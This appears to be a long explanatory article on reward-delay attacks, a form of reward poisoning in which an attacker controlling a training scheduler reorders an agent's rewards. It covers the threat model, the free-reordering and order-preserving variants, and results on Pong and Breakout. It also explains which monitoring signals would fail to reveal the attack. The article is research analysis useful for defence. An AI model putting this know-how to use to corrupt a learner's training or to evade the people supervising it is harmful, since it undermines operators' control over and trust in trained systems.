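# Detecting a reward-delay attack from the training of a Q-learning agent

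## What is a reward-delay attack on a Q-learning agent?

A reward-delay attack sabotages a reinforcement-learning system during training. In this type of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical scores, called rewards, that follow its actions. The attacker changes when rewards arrive but not their values, so that the agent credits them to actions that did not earn them. Sarkar, Feng and colleagues introduced the attack in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and tested it on agents learning the Atari games Pong and Breakout. Theirs appears to be the only paper devoted to it.

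Tampering with an agent's rewards is called reward poisoning. In most studies of it, the attacker changes the rewards' values, for instance by adding some amount to the true figure. An inflated reward may look odd to someone who reads the log, but a delayed reward has a value that the environment really produced, so detecting the attack is harder than it first seems. Whoever supervises the training has to look for the damage in what the agent learns, or for the delay itself.

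### Q-learning

At every time step, an agent observes the state of its environment (in Pong, roughly the positions of the ball and paddles), picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns actions to states. A good policy maximises the discounted sum of future rewards, which may mean giving up a reward now for a larger one later. Discounting multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step until it arrives. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts as 7.29 now.

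Q-learning attaches a number to every pair of a state and an action. This Q-value is the agent's estimate of the discounted future reward from taking that action in that state and acting as well as possible afterwards. An agent with correct Q-values needs nothing else in order to act well, since the best action in any state is the one with the highest Q-value. The agent begins with arbitrary values and corrects one of them after each step. The rule, in a slightly rearranged form of the one that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, analysed, is:

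new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions b available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The sum r + γ × max Q(s′, b) is the update target. The whole bracketed expression is the temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the difference between that target and the current estimate.

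In an invented example, α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the current Q-value is 2.0. The action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state whose best Q-value is 3.0. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so the TD error is 1.7 and the Q-value rises to 2.17. If a reward of −1 from another step arrived in place of the 1, the target would be 1.7 and the TD error −0.3. The Q-value would then fall to 1.97, even though the action had earned a reward of 1.

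Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-values kept in a table converge to the correct ones with probability 1. Their theorem requires bounded rewards, infinitely many trials of every action in every state, and learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The set-up also assumes that the mean reward depends only on the current state and action. A reward whose entire distribution depends only on the current state and action is called a Markov reward.

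In the proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine the agent's history as a deck of cards. Each card records the state, action, next state, reward and learning rate for one step. The next state on one card need not be the starting state on the following card. But the entries on each card must come from the same step, because the proof requires the rewards recorded for a state and action to average out to that pair's true mean. A reward-delay attacker leaves the states and actions in place and swaps the rewards between cards.

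### What a deep Q-network adds

A table of Q-values is no use when the state is a screen image, because the agent will hardly ever see the same screen twice. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared TD error. Unlike in a table, an update for one state also shifts the estimates for other states.

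*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) describes a version of the algorithm with a replay buffer. The agent stores each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) in the buffer and learns from random samples of these transitions. Random sampling breaks up the correlations between successive steps and, as *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) notes, lets the agent process transitions in a different order from the one in which it experienced them. While gathering data, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value and occasionally takes a random one. An agent's rule for choosing actions during training, including random exploration, is its behaviour policy.

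Experience replay shuffles whole transitions, so each reward stays with its own state and action. A DQN can therefore learn from shuffled experience but still be harmed by rewards attached to the wrong transitions. Replay may even increase the harm from a misplaced reward, since a transition that enters the buffer with the wrong reward can be used in many updates before it drops out.

Most DQNs also have a target network, a copy of the main network that supplies the Q-values for the update target. Training refreshes this copy only periodically, so the target does not shift with every weight update. Sarkar and colleagues used a Double DQN, in which one network selects the best next action and the other estimates its value, to reduce overestimation. Their agent also had a duelling architecture, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action in it. None of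 these features checks whether a reward belongs to the step on which it arrives.

### Learning curves and the two kinds of return

Researchers usually follow training by watching the learning curve, which plots the return of each episode over the course of training. An episode is one game or one attempt at the task, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The curve may show training returns, which include the results of the learner's exploratory mistakes, or evaluation returns, which come from separate test episodes.

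Researchers have measured performance both in a separate evaluation phase and during training. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which presented a standard collection of Atari games for testing agents, trains each agent for 5,000 episodes, then switches learning off for 500 evaluation episodes and reports the scores from those, averaged over 30 trials. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) argued for reporting the average score over the last k training episodes instead, partly because an unstable method's collapses during those episodes then lower its score.

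In an ordinary experiment, the choice between training return and evaluation return depends on convenience and on what the agent should be good at. The choice matters more when someone may be tampering with the rewards. The training return is the sum of the rewards the attacker can tamper with, whereas a scorer outside the attacker's control can compute the evaluation return. That advantage is lost if the scorer runs through the same compromised software. Sarkar and colleagues scored their learner on test episodes after each training episode, so their published curves show evaluation returns.

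### Late consequences and late deliveries

In this field, "delayed reward" usually refers to something harmless. Watkins first proposed Q-learning in a doctoral thesis titled "Learning from Delayed Rewards", according to notes on the algorithm from Royal Holloway, University of London. The delay in that title is between an action and its consequences.

In chess, the standard example, single moves are hard to score, so the designer gives a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for every move before that. The true reward for an opening move is 0, and it arrives on time. Q-learning can still learn the value of early moves because its update target includes the value of the next state. The Q-value of the winning move rises first. The next time the agent makes the move before it, that higher value enters the target and raises the earlier move's Q-value, and so on back through the game. With γ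 = 0.9 and a forced line of play, the correct values are 1 for the agent's last move, 0.9 for the one before it and 0.81 for the one before that.

*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a doctoral thesis, distinguishes sparse reward, as in the chess case, from "reward collection delay", in which the reward for a given step is well defined but reaches the agent some steps later. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026), a paper on systems of several agents, defines reward delay in the same way and lists it alongside observation delay, in which the agent sees an old state, and action delay, in which its choice takes effect late. Both works set reward delay aside and focus on the other types.

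According to the thesis, a late reward often does little harm. If it comes with a label identifying the transition that earned it, the learner can wait for the reward and assign it to that transition. This slows learning but barely affects the final policy. When the delay is anonymous, meaning the reward has no such label, the learner must work out which of its past actions earned it. The thesis reports finding no reinforcement learning research on anonymous delays of well-defined per-step rewards, although there was some on bandits, a simpler problem with no states.

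*Reinforcement Learning with Delayed, Composite, and Partially Anonymous Reward* (2023) partly addresses this problem. It assumes the learner can tell which state a reward came from, but not which action. Its algorithm therefore uses a single action per state throughout a period of training. The total reward received for that state during the period then differs from what the action earned only by rewards that spill over from the previous period or into the next. The analysis bounds this spillover by d with high probability. The method requires d to be known in advance, and the analysis does not hold if the rewards are fully anonymous.

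An ordinary Q-learning agent under a reward-delay attack has less information than any of these learners. It gets no label and no bound, and it treats every reward as on time, so it credits each reward to the step on which it arrives. The reward it observes for a given state and action therefore depends on what it did several steps ago and on what the attacker chose to hold back. This reward is no longer Markov, so the convergence theorem of Watkins and Dayan no longer applies.

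### The threat model

Sarkar and colleagues, who presented their work at GameSec 2022, a conference on game theory and security, use robots to explain how an attacker could control the timing of a reward but not its value. When a car learns to stay in its lane on a test track, software has to compute the reward from camera images and positioning data. This computation competes with many other tasks for the processor, and a scheduler decides which task runs when.

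The attacker in their model has taken over the scheduler, the component that decides when tasks run. They give the example of ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, a common software framework for robots, where an intruder with access to the software can replace the scheduler. The intruder can then make the reward task for one step run after the reward task for a later step. They also assume that the replacement could go unnoticed for a long time as long as it does nothing overtly malicious, but their experiments do not include anyone looking for the intruder.

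The attacker can read the learner's memory but cannot write to it. It can therefore see the current Q-network and the latest state, action, reward and next state. It might read the memory through the core of the operating system or through a side channel, which means inferring what is in memory from traces such as the use of the processor's cache. Writing is often much harder because operating systems isolate processes from one another. An attacker with write access could change the reward values directly and would not need to delay them.

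The attacker keeps a store of past rewards, which the paper calls a disk. Each new reward goes into the store, the attacker picks one to release, and the learner records its transition with that reward in place of the true one. The maximum delay for a reward was 8 steps in most of the experiments and 16 in some. This limit is meant to keep the attack from being too obvious, and the store permanently drops any reward that exceeds it.

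Sarkar and colleagues study two sets of rules for choosing from the store. Under free reordering, the attacker may release any reward it holds, in any order. Reward shifting is more restricted because it assumes the learner has a minimal defence, secure timestamps that expose any reward arriving out of sequence. To avoid detection, the attacker must always release a reward newer than the last one released and discard any older ones it skips. Rewards can then arrive late or go missing, but they stay in order. The learner checks only this order, not whether each reward matches its step.

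### Both variants on six steps

The following example uses invented rewards and a maximum delay of three steps. The attacker must first hold back some rewards, because if it released one at every step from the beginning, it would only ever have the current reward to release. When the example starts, it already holds two rewards of 0 from the previous two steps. The table shows in brackets the step each reward came from.

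| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward earned | +1 | −1 | +2 | 0 | −2 | +3 |
| Received under free reordering | 0 (stock) | +1 (step 1) | −1 (step 2) | 0 (step 4) | +2 (step 3) | −2 (step 5) |
| Received under reward shifting | 0 (stock) | 0 (stock) | +1 (step 1) | −1 (step 2) | +2 (step 3) | −2 (step 5) |

Under free reordering, the attacker releases the 0 from step 4 on time and holds the +2 from step 3 for one more step, so that the learner credits it to the action at step 5, which had earned −2. The reward from step 4 then reaches the learner before the reward from step 3, and a check on the order of timestamps would catch this. Under reward shifting, each reward arrives two steps late through step 5. At step 6 the attacker discards the 0 from step 4, which reduces the delay to one step, and the timestamps stay in increasing order throughout.

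The order constraint barely limits this attacker. In both rows, the worst of the six actions, at step 5, gets a reward of +2, and the best, at step 6, gets −2. The agent earned a total of 3 over the six steps but received 0 under either variant, because the +3 from step 6 is still in the store and may be released later. The attacker discarded only rewards of zero. An attacker who chooses carefully which rewards to discard can therefore keep a long episode's training return close to its true value.

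### What the attacker is after

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the trained policy to collect as little reward as possible, and success means a low score on test episodes. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the agent to take one or more chosen actions in certain states and does not care what it does elsewhere. Success is then the share of visits to those target states in which the trained agent takes a desired action. In the Pong and Breakout experiments, the desired action was to stay still, and the target states were those in which a well-trained agent would have done something else.

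Sarkar and colleagues train a second deep Q-learning agent, the attacker, to choose which reward to release. It observes the learner's network, the learner's latest transition and the contents of the store. The attack's success can be measured only after the learner finishes training, which is too late for the attacker to learn from. The researchers therefore reward the attacker at every step for how far the released reward would push the learner's Q-values in the desired direction. The attacker can compute this in advance because it can read the learner's network.

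The paper also includes a simpler, fixed rule for targeted attacks. In a target state, the attacker releases the largest stored reward if the learner currently prefers a desired action and the smallest if it does not. In all other states, it releases a stored reward at random. The two baselines are simpler still. One releases a random stored reward at every step, and the other delays every reward by the same number of steps. Neither baseline needs to read the learner's memory, yet both did about as well as the trained attacker under free reordering when the goal was only to ruin the training.

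## What did the learning curves look like when the attack was tried?

When Sarkar and colleagues delayed the rewards of agents learning Pong and Breakout, the learning curves stayed almost flat, with test scores close to the worst possible in both games. Agents with correctly timed rewards learned to play well. Anyone watching the curves would have known that training was failing, but could not have identified the cause from them.

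The researchers ran both games in OpenAI Gym, a standard software library of test environments. The agent sees each game as a 210 by 160 pixel colour image. In Pong it gets +1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses, and the game ends when one side reaches 21, so scores run from −21 to 21. In Breakout it earns points by knocking out bricks and cannot lose any, so the lowest score is 0. The curves plot the learner's total reward on test episodes against the number of training episodes.

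### Attacks meant only to ruin the training

With free reordering and a maximum delay of 8 steps, the test score stayed near −21 in Pong, the score for losing every point, and near 0 in Breakout. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, random play scores −20.4 in Pong and 1.2 in Breakout, so the attacked agents played about as well as random.

The trained attacker had a fairly elaborate objective. For each reward it might release, it computes the Q-values the learner would have after an update with that reward. It turns these new Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher values. It then uses the probabilities to average the learner's current Q-values, and its own reward is minus that average:

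attacker's reward = − Σ π′(s, a) × Q(s, a)

Here Q is the learner's current estimate, π′ is the softmax of the updated estimate, and the sum runs over the actions available in the current state. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 2 and 1. If the attacker releases a reward that leaves both unchanged, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the attacker's own reward is −1.73. If it releases one that lowers the first Q-value to 1, the actions become equally likely and its own reward rises to −1.5. The attacker therefore learns to turn the learner away from the action the learner currently rates highest. Its forecast of the learner's update is approximate, because it uses the latest transitions while the learner updates on a random sample from its replay buffer.

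The random and fixed-delay baselines sabotaged learning about as well as the attack did, so none of this machinery was needed. The fixed-delay baseline delayed every reward by exactly 8 steps, which kept the rewards in their original order. It therefore suggests that delay alone was enough to prevent learning, although Sarkar and colleagues conclude from their experiments that almost any reshuffling prevents it.

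Raising the maximum delay from 8 to 16 steps made the attack only very slightly more effective, which surprised the researchers. This may be because an agent that already loses every point in Pong or scores 0 in Breakout cannot do any worse. These minimum scores may also hide differences between the trained attacker and the baselines. Testing delays of 1, 2 or 4 steps would have been more informative, because it could have shown where learning starts to break down. Without such runs, nobody knows whether a milder attack would flatten the curve or only make it rise slowly and level off too low. A supervisor could easily blame the slower learning on poorly chosen settings.

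Forcing the rewards to arrive in order, as secure timestamps would, helped very little. In these runs the attacker filled a store of 8 rewards, discarded some of the oldest and released the rest in sequence. A setting called the drop index, with a maximum of 4, determined how many it discarded. Pong scores stayed near −20, about one point per game better than under free reordering but still no better than random play. Breakout scores stayed far below those of normal training. Picking the drop index at random also did severe damage, but the trained attacker now did noticeably better than this baseline, and its lead grew during training.

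The researchers also attacked pre-trained Q-networks by delaying rewards as training continued. Test scores fell quickly in both games, with and without the order constraint. Sarkar and colleagues describe the decline as exponential but give no fitted rate. Random attacks were again highly effective.

The attack can therefore destroy a working policy as well as prevent one from forming. A supervisor would be more likely to notice it in the pre-trained agents, because their scores fall steeply from a good level. In a new agent the curve never rises, but a new Pong agent starts near −21 and can stay there for a while even in normal training.

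### How far to trust these results

Sarkar and colleagues used versions of the games that let them control all the randomness by fixing a seed at the start of each episode. They do not state how many seeds they used or how often they repeated each run. Results in deep reinforcement learning can vary a lot between runs that differ only in their seed. This is a minor concern for the main finding, because the gap between losing every point and playing well is very large and appeared in both games under several attack rules, but it is a bigger concern for smaller differences, such as the trained attacker's lead over random shifting.

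The horizontal axis also puts the attacked agents at a disadvantage because it counts episodes, while a DQN learns from individual steps and bad players have shorter games. A Breakout agent that never hits the ball soon runs out of lives, and a 21–0 loss in Pong takes less time than a close match. At the same point on the axis, an attacked agent has probably had fewer updates than a normal one. Its failure may therefore look more complete than it would on an axis of time steps, although having fewer updates cannot explain why the pre-trained agents got worse.

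Experiments on non-malicious delays also give reason to want a replication, because late rewards in those experiments tend to reduce performance gradually. In *Disentangling Dynamics and Returns* (2019), the learners controlled simulated robots. Each reward came d steps late, and the learner got any outstanding rewards at the end of the episode. All the algorithms became gradually worse as d increased, but the paper's own method still performed well at delays of up to 64 steps. *Foresee then Evaluate* (2021), a later version of the same work, includes a partial remedy for DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions. DDPG did better when its update target covered 2d steps of rewards, enough to include the late ones, but it remained much worse than a version that used the paper's method.

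*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) reports the closest comparison to the fixed-delay baseline. Its experiments delayed a DQN's rewards by a set number of steps, both on small artificial problems with 8 states and 8 actions and on the Atari game Q*bert. The artificial problems used 10 seeds for each of five delay settings. Delay hurt performance, and tests of tabular Q-learning gave qualitatively similar results. Rajan and colleagues hold that agents can still converge eventually when rewards are late, but that they need more experience and learn less steadily.

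The timing of Pong makes total failure at 8 steps even more puzzling. Points usually come dozens of steps apart, so a store of 8 rewards will rarely contain more than one that isn't zero. Ordinary Q-learning already copes with a long gap between a paddle movement and the point it decides, so another 8 steps should make little difference. The results could still be right, since the other experiments used different tasks and algorithms. But Sarkar and colleagues found an agent that hardly learned at all, and a longer training run might show one that learns slowly.

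There appears to be no published replication. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, cites the original paper without testing the attack, and its description is unreliable. It credits the paper with a framework called "Asynchronous Reward Injection" and with inducing the target actions in 75% of target states. Neither the name nor the number is in the original paper's text, although someone could have read 75% off a plot. The survey also classes the attack as black-box, meaning that the attacker has no access to the learner's internals, but the trained attacker reads the learner's Q-network. The closest later work is *ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026), which changed the decisions of language-model agents by delaying their tools' responses, but those models were already trained.

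### Targeted attacks

For the targeted attacks, the researchers reported a success rate instead of a score. This was the share of visits to target states in which the agent stayed still. To pick the target states, they first trained an agent without interference. Any state in which the best action according to that agent's Q-network was to move became a target.

The trained attacker's reward was simpler than in the untargeted case. It was based on cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, in this case the learner's action probabilities and the desired ones. The attacker received +1 when an update to the learner reduced the mismatch and −1 when an update increased it.

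Choosing rewards carefully clearly made the attack more successful. In both games the trained attacker succeeded much more often than the best baseline, and its success rate rose during training. The baselines' success rates stayed level in Breakout and fell slightly in Pong, and Sarkar and colleagues attributed these rates to chance. The simpler fixed rule was also highly effective. Doubling the maximum delay to 16 steps made no difference. When rewards had to stay in order, the trained attacker still beat random shifting, and its lead grew during training.

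Sarkar and colleagues did not report returns for the targeted runs. Those returns would have been useful because a targeted attack seems the most likely to leave a normal-looking learning curve. An agent that misbehaves only in a few chosen states could still score well overall.

That outcome is unlikely with these targets, however, because they included every state in which a good player would move. An agent that fully obeyed the attacker would keep its paddle still whenever it needed to move, and would presumably lose. The success rate also cannot replace the missing returns. An agent that never moved would have a success rate of 100%, so a high rate could mean either that the attacker controlled the agent precisely or that the agent's play had collapsed in general.

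### What the training return would have shown

All the score curves in the paper come from test episodes, but many practitioners watch the training return instead. Delaying rewards does little on its own to hide the damage in that return, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If every reward from an episode reaches the learner before the episode ends, the undiscounted training return is exactly right, however much the attacker has reordered the rewards. For example, an agent that loses a training game 21–0 still gets a logged return of −21.

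*Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) uses the same property for a harmless purpose. The researchers withheld the score in Breakout, Tennis and Pac-Man until the end of each game. They note that this makes learning harder but does not change the optimisation problem, although strictly the problem stays the same only if rewards are undiscounted.

Real attacks depart a little from pure reordering. The logged return of an episode works out as follows:

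logged return = earned return + rewards carried over from earlier episodes − rewards still in the store − rewards discarded

Rewards left in the store make little difference to the logged returns. In Pong the deciding point always falls on the last step of the game, so a delay of even one step leaves it in the store. A 21–0 loss is then logged as −20. If the attacker releases that point during the next game, the errors cancel, and with at most one point in the store, the average over 100 games is off by no more than 0.01. If the attacker instead empties the store between games, each logged return is off by one point. Sarkar and colleagues do not specify which their attacker does.

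Discarded rewards, which are possible under both sets of rules, matter more. An attacker who discarded a quarter of all rewards, regardless of their value, would turn a 21–0 loss into a logged return of about −16 on average. Discarding mainly lost points could raise the logged return further. The training return would then differ from the score on independent test episodes, and a supervisor who tracked both could see the difference.

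Reordering rewards without changing their values creates no such gap. If the agent learns nothing, both curves stay flat and accurately reflect how badly it plays. An attacker who can change reward values can add to them, making the training curve rise while the agent gets worse.

A supervisor who saw a flat learning curve would probably check the agent's value estimates next. Sarkar and colleagues did not test a monitor or plot Q-values or TD errors, so their experiments don't show whether either would have looked abnormal.

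## What does a late reward do to the value estimates?

A late reward tends to shrink the differences between the Q-values of the actions in a state, and in some problems it removes or reverses them. The average Q-value can still look right. The harm to the agent depends largely on whether its state, when the reward arrives, still shows what it did to earn it.

No published paper appears to work out how a reward-delay attack changes the value estimates in Q-learning. The derivation and numerical examples below are original calculations unless a source is cited, and nobody has checked them against an attacked agent.

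### Learning from the previous step's reward

Suppose every reward arrives exactly one step late. When the agent takes action a in state s, Q-learning then records the previous step's reward under that pair. Over many visits the recorded rewards average out, and the agent learns as if the pair paid:

R′(s, a) = average reward of the previous step, given that the agent is now in s and takes a

Suppose also that the behaviour policy is fixed and depends only on the current state. Anyone who knows that the agent is in s then learns nothing more about the previous step from seeing which action it takes next. The average is the same for every action in s, so R′(s, a) reduces to R′(s). The learned Q-values satisfy:

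Q′(s, a) = R′(s) + γ × average of max Q′(s′, b)

The average is over the states s′ that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s, and the maximum is over the actions b available in s′.

The action gap is the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions in a state. R′(s) is the same for both actions, so it cancels, leaving only the difference between the next states' values. An action's own reward no longer enters its Q-value directly. It arrives in the next state, where it raises R′, but the action gets credit for it only if that state follows this action more often than it follows others.

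The same argument works for any fixed delay of d steps, with the reward from d steps earlier in place of the previous one.

In a table, the Q-values do settle on this solution. Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, proved that tabular Q-learning can converge with probability 1 even when the rewards are not Markov. Their theorem requires the average reward recorded for each state and action to settle down in the long run, and likewise the frequencies of the next states. The agent must also keep trying every pair, with a learning rate that falls in proportion to the number of visits. The limit solves the usual Q-learning equation, but with the long-run average in place of the true reward. (Kara and Yüksel work with costs to minimise, which only reverses the signs.)

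A fixed delay meets these conditions if the problem is finite, the behaviour policy is fixed and the agent keeps returning to every state. So although Watkins and Dayan's theorem no longer applies under the attack, the Q-values can still converge smoothly to the solution of a different problem.

*Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes* (Kara, 2026) describes that different problem as an artificial Markov problem built from the long-run averages of the real process. The artificial problem's rewards and transitions depend on the policy the agent used to explore. Under a delay, exploration can therefore affect the limit of the Q-values, whereas in an ordinary Markov problem it affects only how fast they converge.

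### One state: the action gap disappears

In a problem with a single state and a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts. If action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, then with timely rewards their Q-values are 1 and 0 whatever the behaviour policy.

When rewards arrive one step late, the learner credits each action with the previous action's reward. Both Q-values then equal the share of steps on which the agent takes A. An agent that prefers A but acts at random on 20% of steps takes A 90% of the time, because half of its random choices are also A.

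| Behaviour policy | Timely Q-values of A and B | Delayed Q-values of A and B | Variance of the delayed reward for a fixed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, 20% random | 1 and 0 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Prefers B, 20% random | 1 and 0 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Chooses uniformly | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |

The agent can no longer tell the actions apart. With timely rewards, each action always gives the same reward. Under the delay, either action may be followed by a reward of 0 or 1. If the learning rate stays at 0.1, this noise makes each Q-value vary around its average with a standard deviation of about 0.07 in the first two rows and 0.11 in the third. Since the averages are equal, the agent's preference between the actions depends on the noise.

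The Q-values also change with the agent's behaviour. If its preference switches from A to B for long enough, both values fall from 0.9 to 0.1, although the environment has not changed.

A supervisor who compared the average predicted value with the average reward would miss all of this. Under the first policy, the delayed agent predicts 0.9 for every action and receives 0.9 per step on average. A healthy agent with the same policy predicts 1 on 90% of steps and 0 on the rest, which also averages 0.9.

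Once the Q-values have converged, the TD errors for each state and action average zero with or without a delay, even when rewards are discounted. A plot of the mean TD error would therefore look normal during an attack, but the mean squared TD error could be higher than it would be without the delay.

### Two states: the best policy survives

In a second problem, action L always leads to state L and action R always leads to state R. Action R gives a reward of 1, action L gives 0, and γ is 0.9. When rewards arrive on time, choosing R forever has a discounted return of 10. The Q-values in both states are therefore 10 for R and 9 for L, so the action gap is 1.

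With a one-step delay, the agent always receives 1 in state R and 0 in state L, because the state records the previous action. The Q-values become:

| Current state | Q-value of R | Q-value of L | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| L | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

The gap has shrunk by a tenth, but R is still the better action in every state. Most of the symptoms from the one-state problem don't appear. The reward for a given state and action never varies, and changing the exploration rate doesn't affect the Q-values. However, state R appears to be worth 10 and state L only 9, when both are actually worth 10. A supervisor would have to know the true values to notice this.

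More generally, if the state identifies every pending reward, a fixed delay of d steps multiplies each action gap by γ^d. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 8 steps, the gaps keep 92% of their size, so the agent should learn almost as well as one whose rewards aren't delayed.

The agent loses this protection if the delay is longer than the history the state records. With a two-step delay in the same problem, state R records that the last action was R, but not the action before it. If the agent uses the same mix of actions in both states, the average late reward is the same in both, and the action gap is zero. All four Q-values are 5 if the agent chooses uniformly, and 9 if it takes R 90% of the time.

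A fixed delay of 8 steps prevented learning in Pong, perhaps partly because the reward arrived after the point was over. During a rally, the ball's movement connects a paddle movement to the point it decides, but that connection is gone once the point ends. If the screen 8 steps later looks much the same whoever won, the learner records a mixture of won and lost points for that screen, and good play earns little credit. This explanation fits Breakout less well, because all its rewards are positive and a ball on its way down from the wall still shows that it has probably just hit a brick.

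### When different histories lead to the same state

A delay can also make the agent prefer the wrong action. Han, Ren and colleagues (2021) give a small example in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, although they study a different kind of delay. They divide time into intervals, and the learner receives a single reward at the end of each interval and zero on all other steps. That reward may depend on everything the agent did during the interval, whereas a reward-delay attack leaves each step with its own reward.

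In their example, each episode lasts two steps and starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A, the agent can choose an action that gives a reward of 0.01 and leads to state C, or one that gives a reward of 1 and leads to state D. In B, its only action gives a reward of -1 and also leads to D. The two settings coincide in this example because the second step gives no reward, so a reward for the whole interval is the same as the first step's reward arriving one step late.

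A visit to C always brings a reward of 0.01. A visit to D brings 1 after a start in A and −1 after a start in B, but the learner cannot distinguish the two cases. Because starts in A and B are equally common, the average reward at D is at most 0, and it reaches 0 only if the agent always takes the better action in A. The learner therefore assigns a higher value to the action worth 0.01 than to the action worth 1.

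Han and colleagues call this fixed-point bias and prove that the agent settles on the worse action even if it starts with the best policy. It then earns an average undiscounted reward of −0.495 per episode, compared with 0 for the best policy.

The action gap can still be large in such a case. Suppose the agent has come to prefer the worse action and explores at random on 20% of steps. It then takes the better action on 10% of its visits to A, and the average reward at D is about −0.82. (The proof by Han and colleagues implies −0.45 because it does not divide by the probability of reaching D. This error does not affect their conclusion.) With γ = 0.9, the Q-values in A are 0.009 for the worse action and −0.74 for the better one. A supervisor looking at these values would see a clear preference and no sign of confusion.

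### A replay buffer that mixes several policies

The derivation assumed a fixed behaviour policy, but the policy changes as the agent learns, and the replay buffer holds experience from many versions of it. Han and colleagues point out that this breaks the independence between an action and the rewards that came before it. Under a single policy, once the state is known, the current action gives no further information about the past, but in a mixed buffer it helps identify which policy the agent was following, and therefore what the agent probably did earlier. Han and colleagues call the resulting error off-policy bias.

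In the one-state problem, this bias happens to help. Suppose half of the buffer comes from a period when the agent preferred A and half from a period when it preferred B, with 20% random actions throughout. Most of the A actions come from the first period, when the previous action was usually also A. The average late reward is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B, so the agent correctly ranks A above B, with an action gap of 0.64.

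The bias can just as easily favor the bad action. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with a good action that gives a reward of 1 and a bad one that gives 0. The state at the second step looks the same whatever the agent did first. Half of the buffer comes from a policy that chose the good action 90% of the time at the first step and 10% at the second. The other half comes from a policy with these percentages reversed. When the first step's reward arrives during the second step, the learner records an average reward of 0.18 for the good second action and 0.82 for the bad one.

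An action gap in the middle of training is therefore weak evidence that rewards are on time. In the one-state problem, the gap would fade once the buffer held experience from a single stable policy. But the fading gap may change the agent's preference and start the process again.

Han and colleagues describe noise as a third problem. In their setting, the reward jumps between zero and the total for a whole interval, so the TD errors in a small batch of transitions vary a lot and the value estimates become unstable. They argue for this effect but don't measure it, and their plot of variance only compares two versions of their own method. They do show that a standard algorithm learned worse than their corrected versions when simulated robots received rewards only every 15 to 20 steps.

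A reward-delay attack adds variance to the value estimates because the late rewards no longer match the current state and action. The attack does not sum rewards, so a late reward is no larger than a timely one. The amount of noise would depend on the task.

### Longer delays and the ends of episodes

Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result that closely fits the fixed-delay attack. They consider an agent whose actions take effect k steps after it chooses them. An ordinary TD update credits the current reward to the action the agent has just chosen, although an action from k steps earlier produced that reward. They prove that these updates assign credit exactly as if the rewards were k steps late. The error disappears if the learner holds each transition for k steps and then pairs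 it with the right reward.

The experiments use two agents that must reach their targets in a small grid. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching both targets gives a reward of 10. When rewards arrived k steps late and the learner paired them with the wrong transitions, the effect on learning depended heavily on how the episode ended. If the episode stopped without delivering the last k rewards, the learner never received the 10 for reaching the targets, and learning suffered badly. Holding transitions until their rewards arrived, and emptying the queue at the end of each episode, restored normal learning.

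A reward-delay attacker who discards stored rewards between episodes would also make the agent lose those rewards. In chess, where the only reward is for winning, the agent would never receive a nonzero reward. Q-values that started at zero would stay there, and the supervisor would see flat value estimates even though the agent sometimes won. If the attacker instead carried the reward over to the next game, the learner would credit it to an opening move of that game.

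Sintes and colleagues also mention that SARSA has a learning bias that grows with the delay. SARSA is a relative of Q-learning whose update target uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. The bias arises because that action came from a policy that is k steps out of date by the time of the update. They consider the bias negligible in tables and more serious in neural networks. This remark does not apply to Q-learning under attack, because it concerns SARSA's target and assumes that the learner has already matched late rewards to the right steps.

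In Q-learning, a longer delay means that discounting further weakens the credit that reaches the right action. It also leaves more time for the state to lose information about which action earned the reward. The effect need not grow evenly with the delay. In the two-state problem, the action gap drops from 0.9 to 0 when the delay increases from one step to two.

### Attackers who do not use a fixed delay

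Random reordering can leave part of the action gap in place, because some rewards still arrive on time. If the attacker always holds eight rewards, including the newest, and releases one at random, the learner gets the right reward one time in eight. The action gap in the one-state problem is then 0.125, and A remains the better action. This gap is small compared with the noise, so learning would be slow, but an agent could still find the right policy with enough training.

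A more capable attacker sees the latest action before choosing which reward to release. The average late reward can then differ between actions, so the gap need not disappear. The attacker can push the gap below zero by releasing zeros after A and saving the rewards of 1 to release after B.

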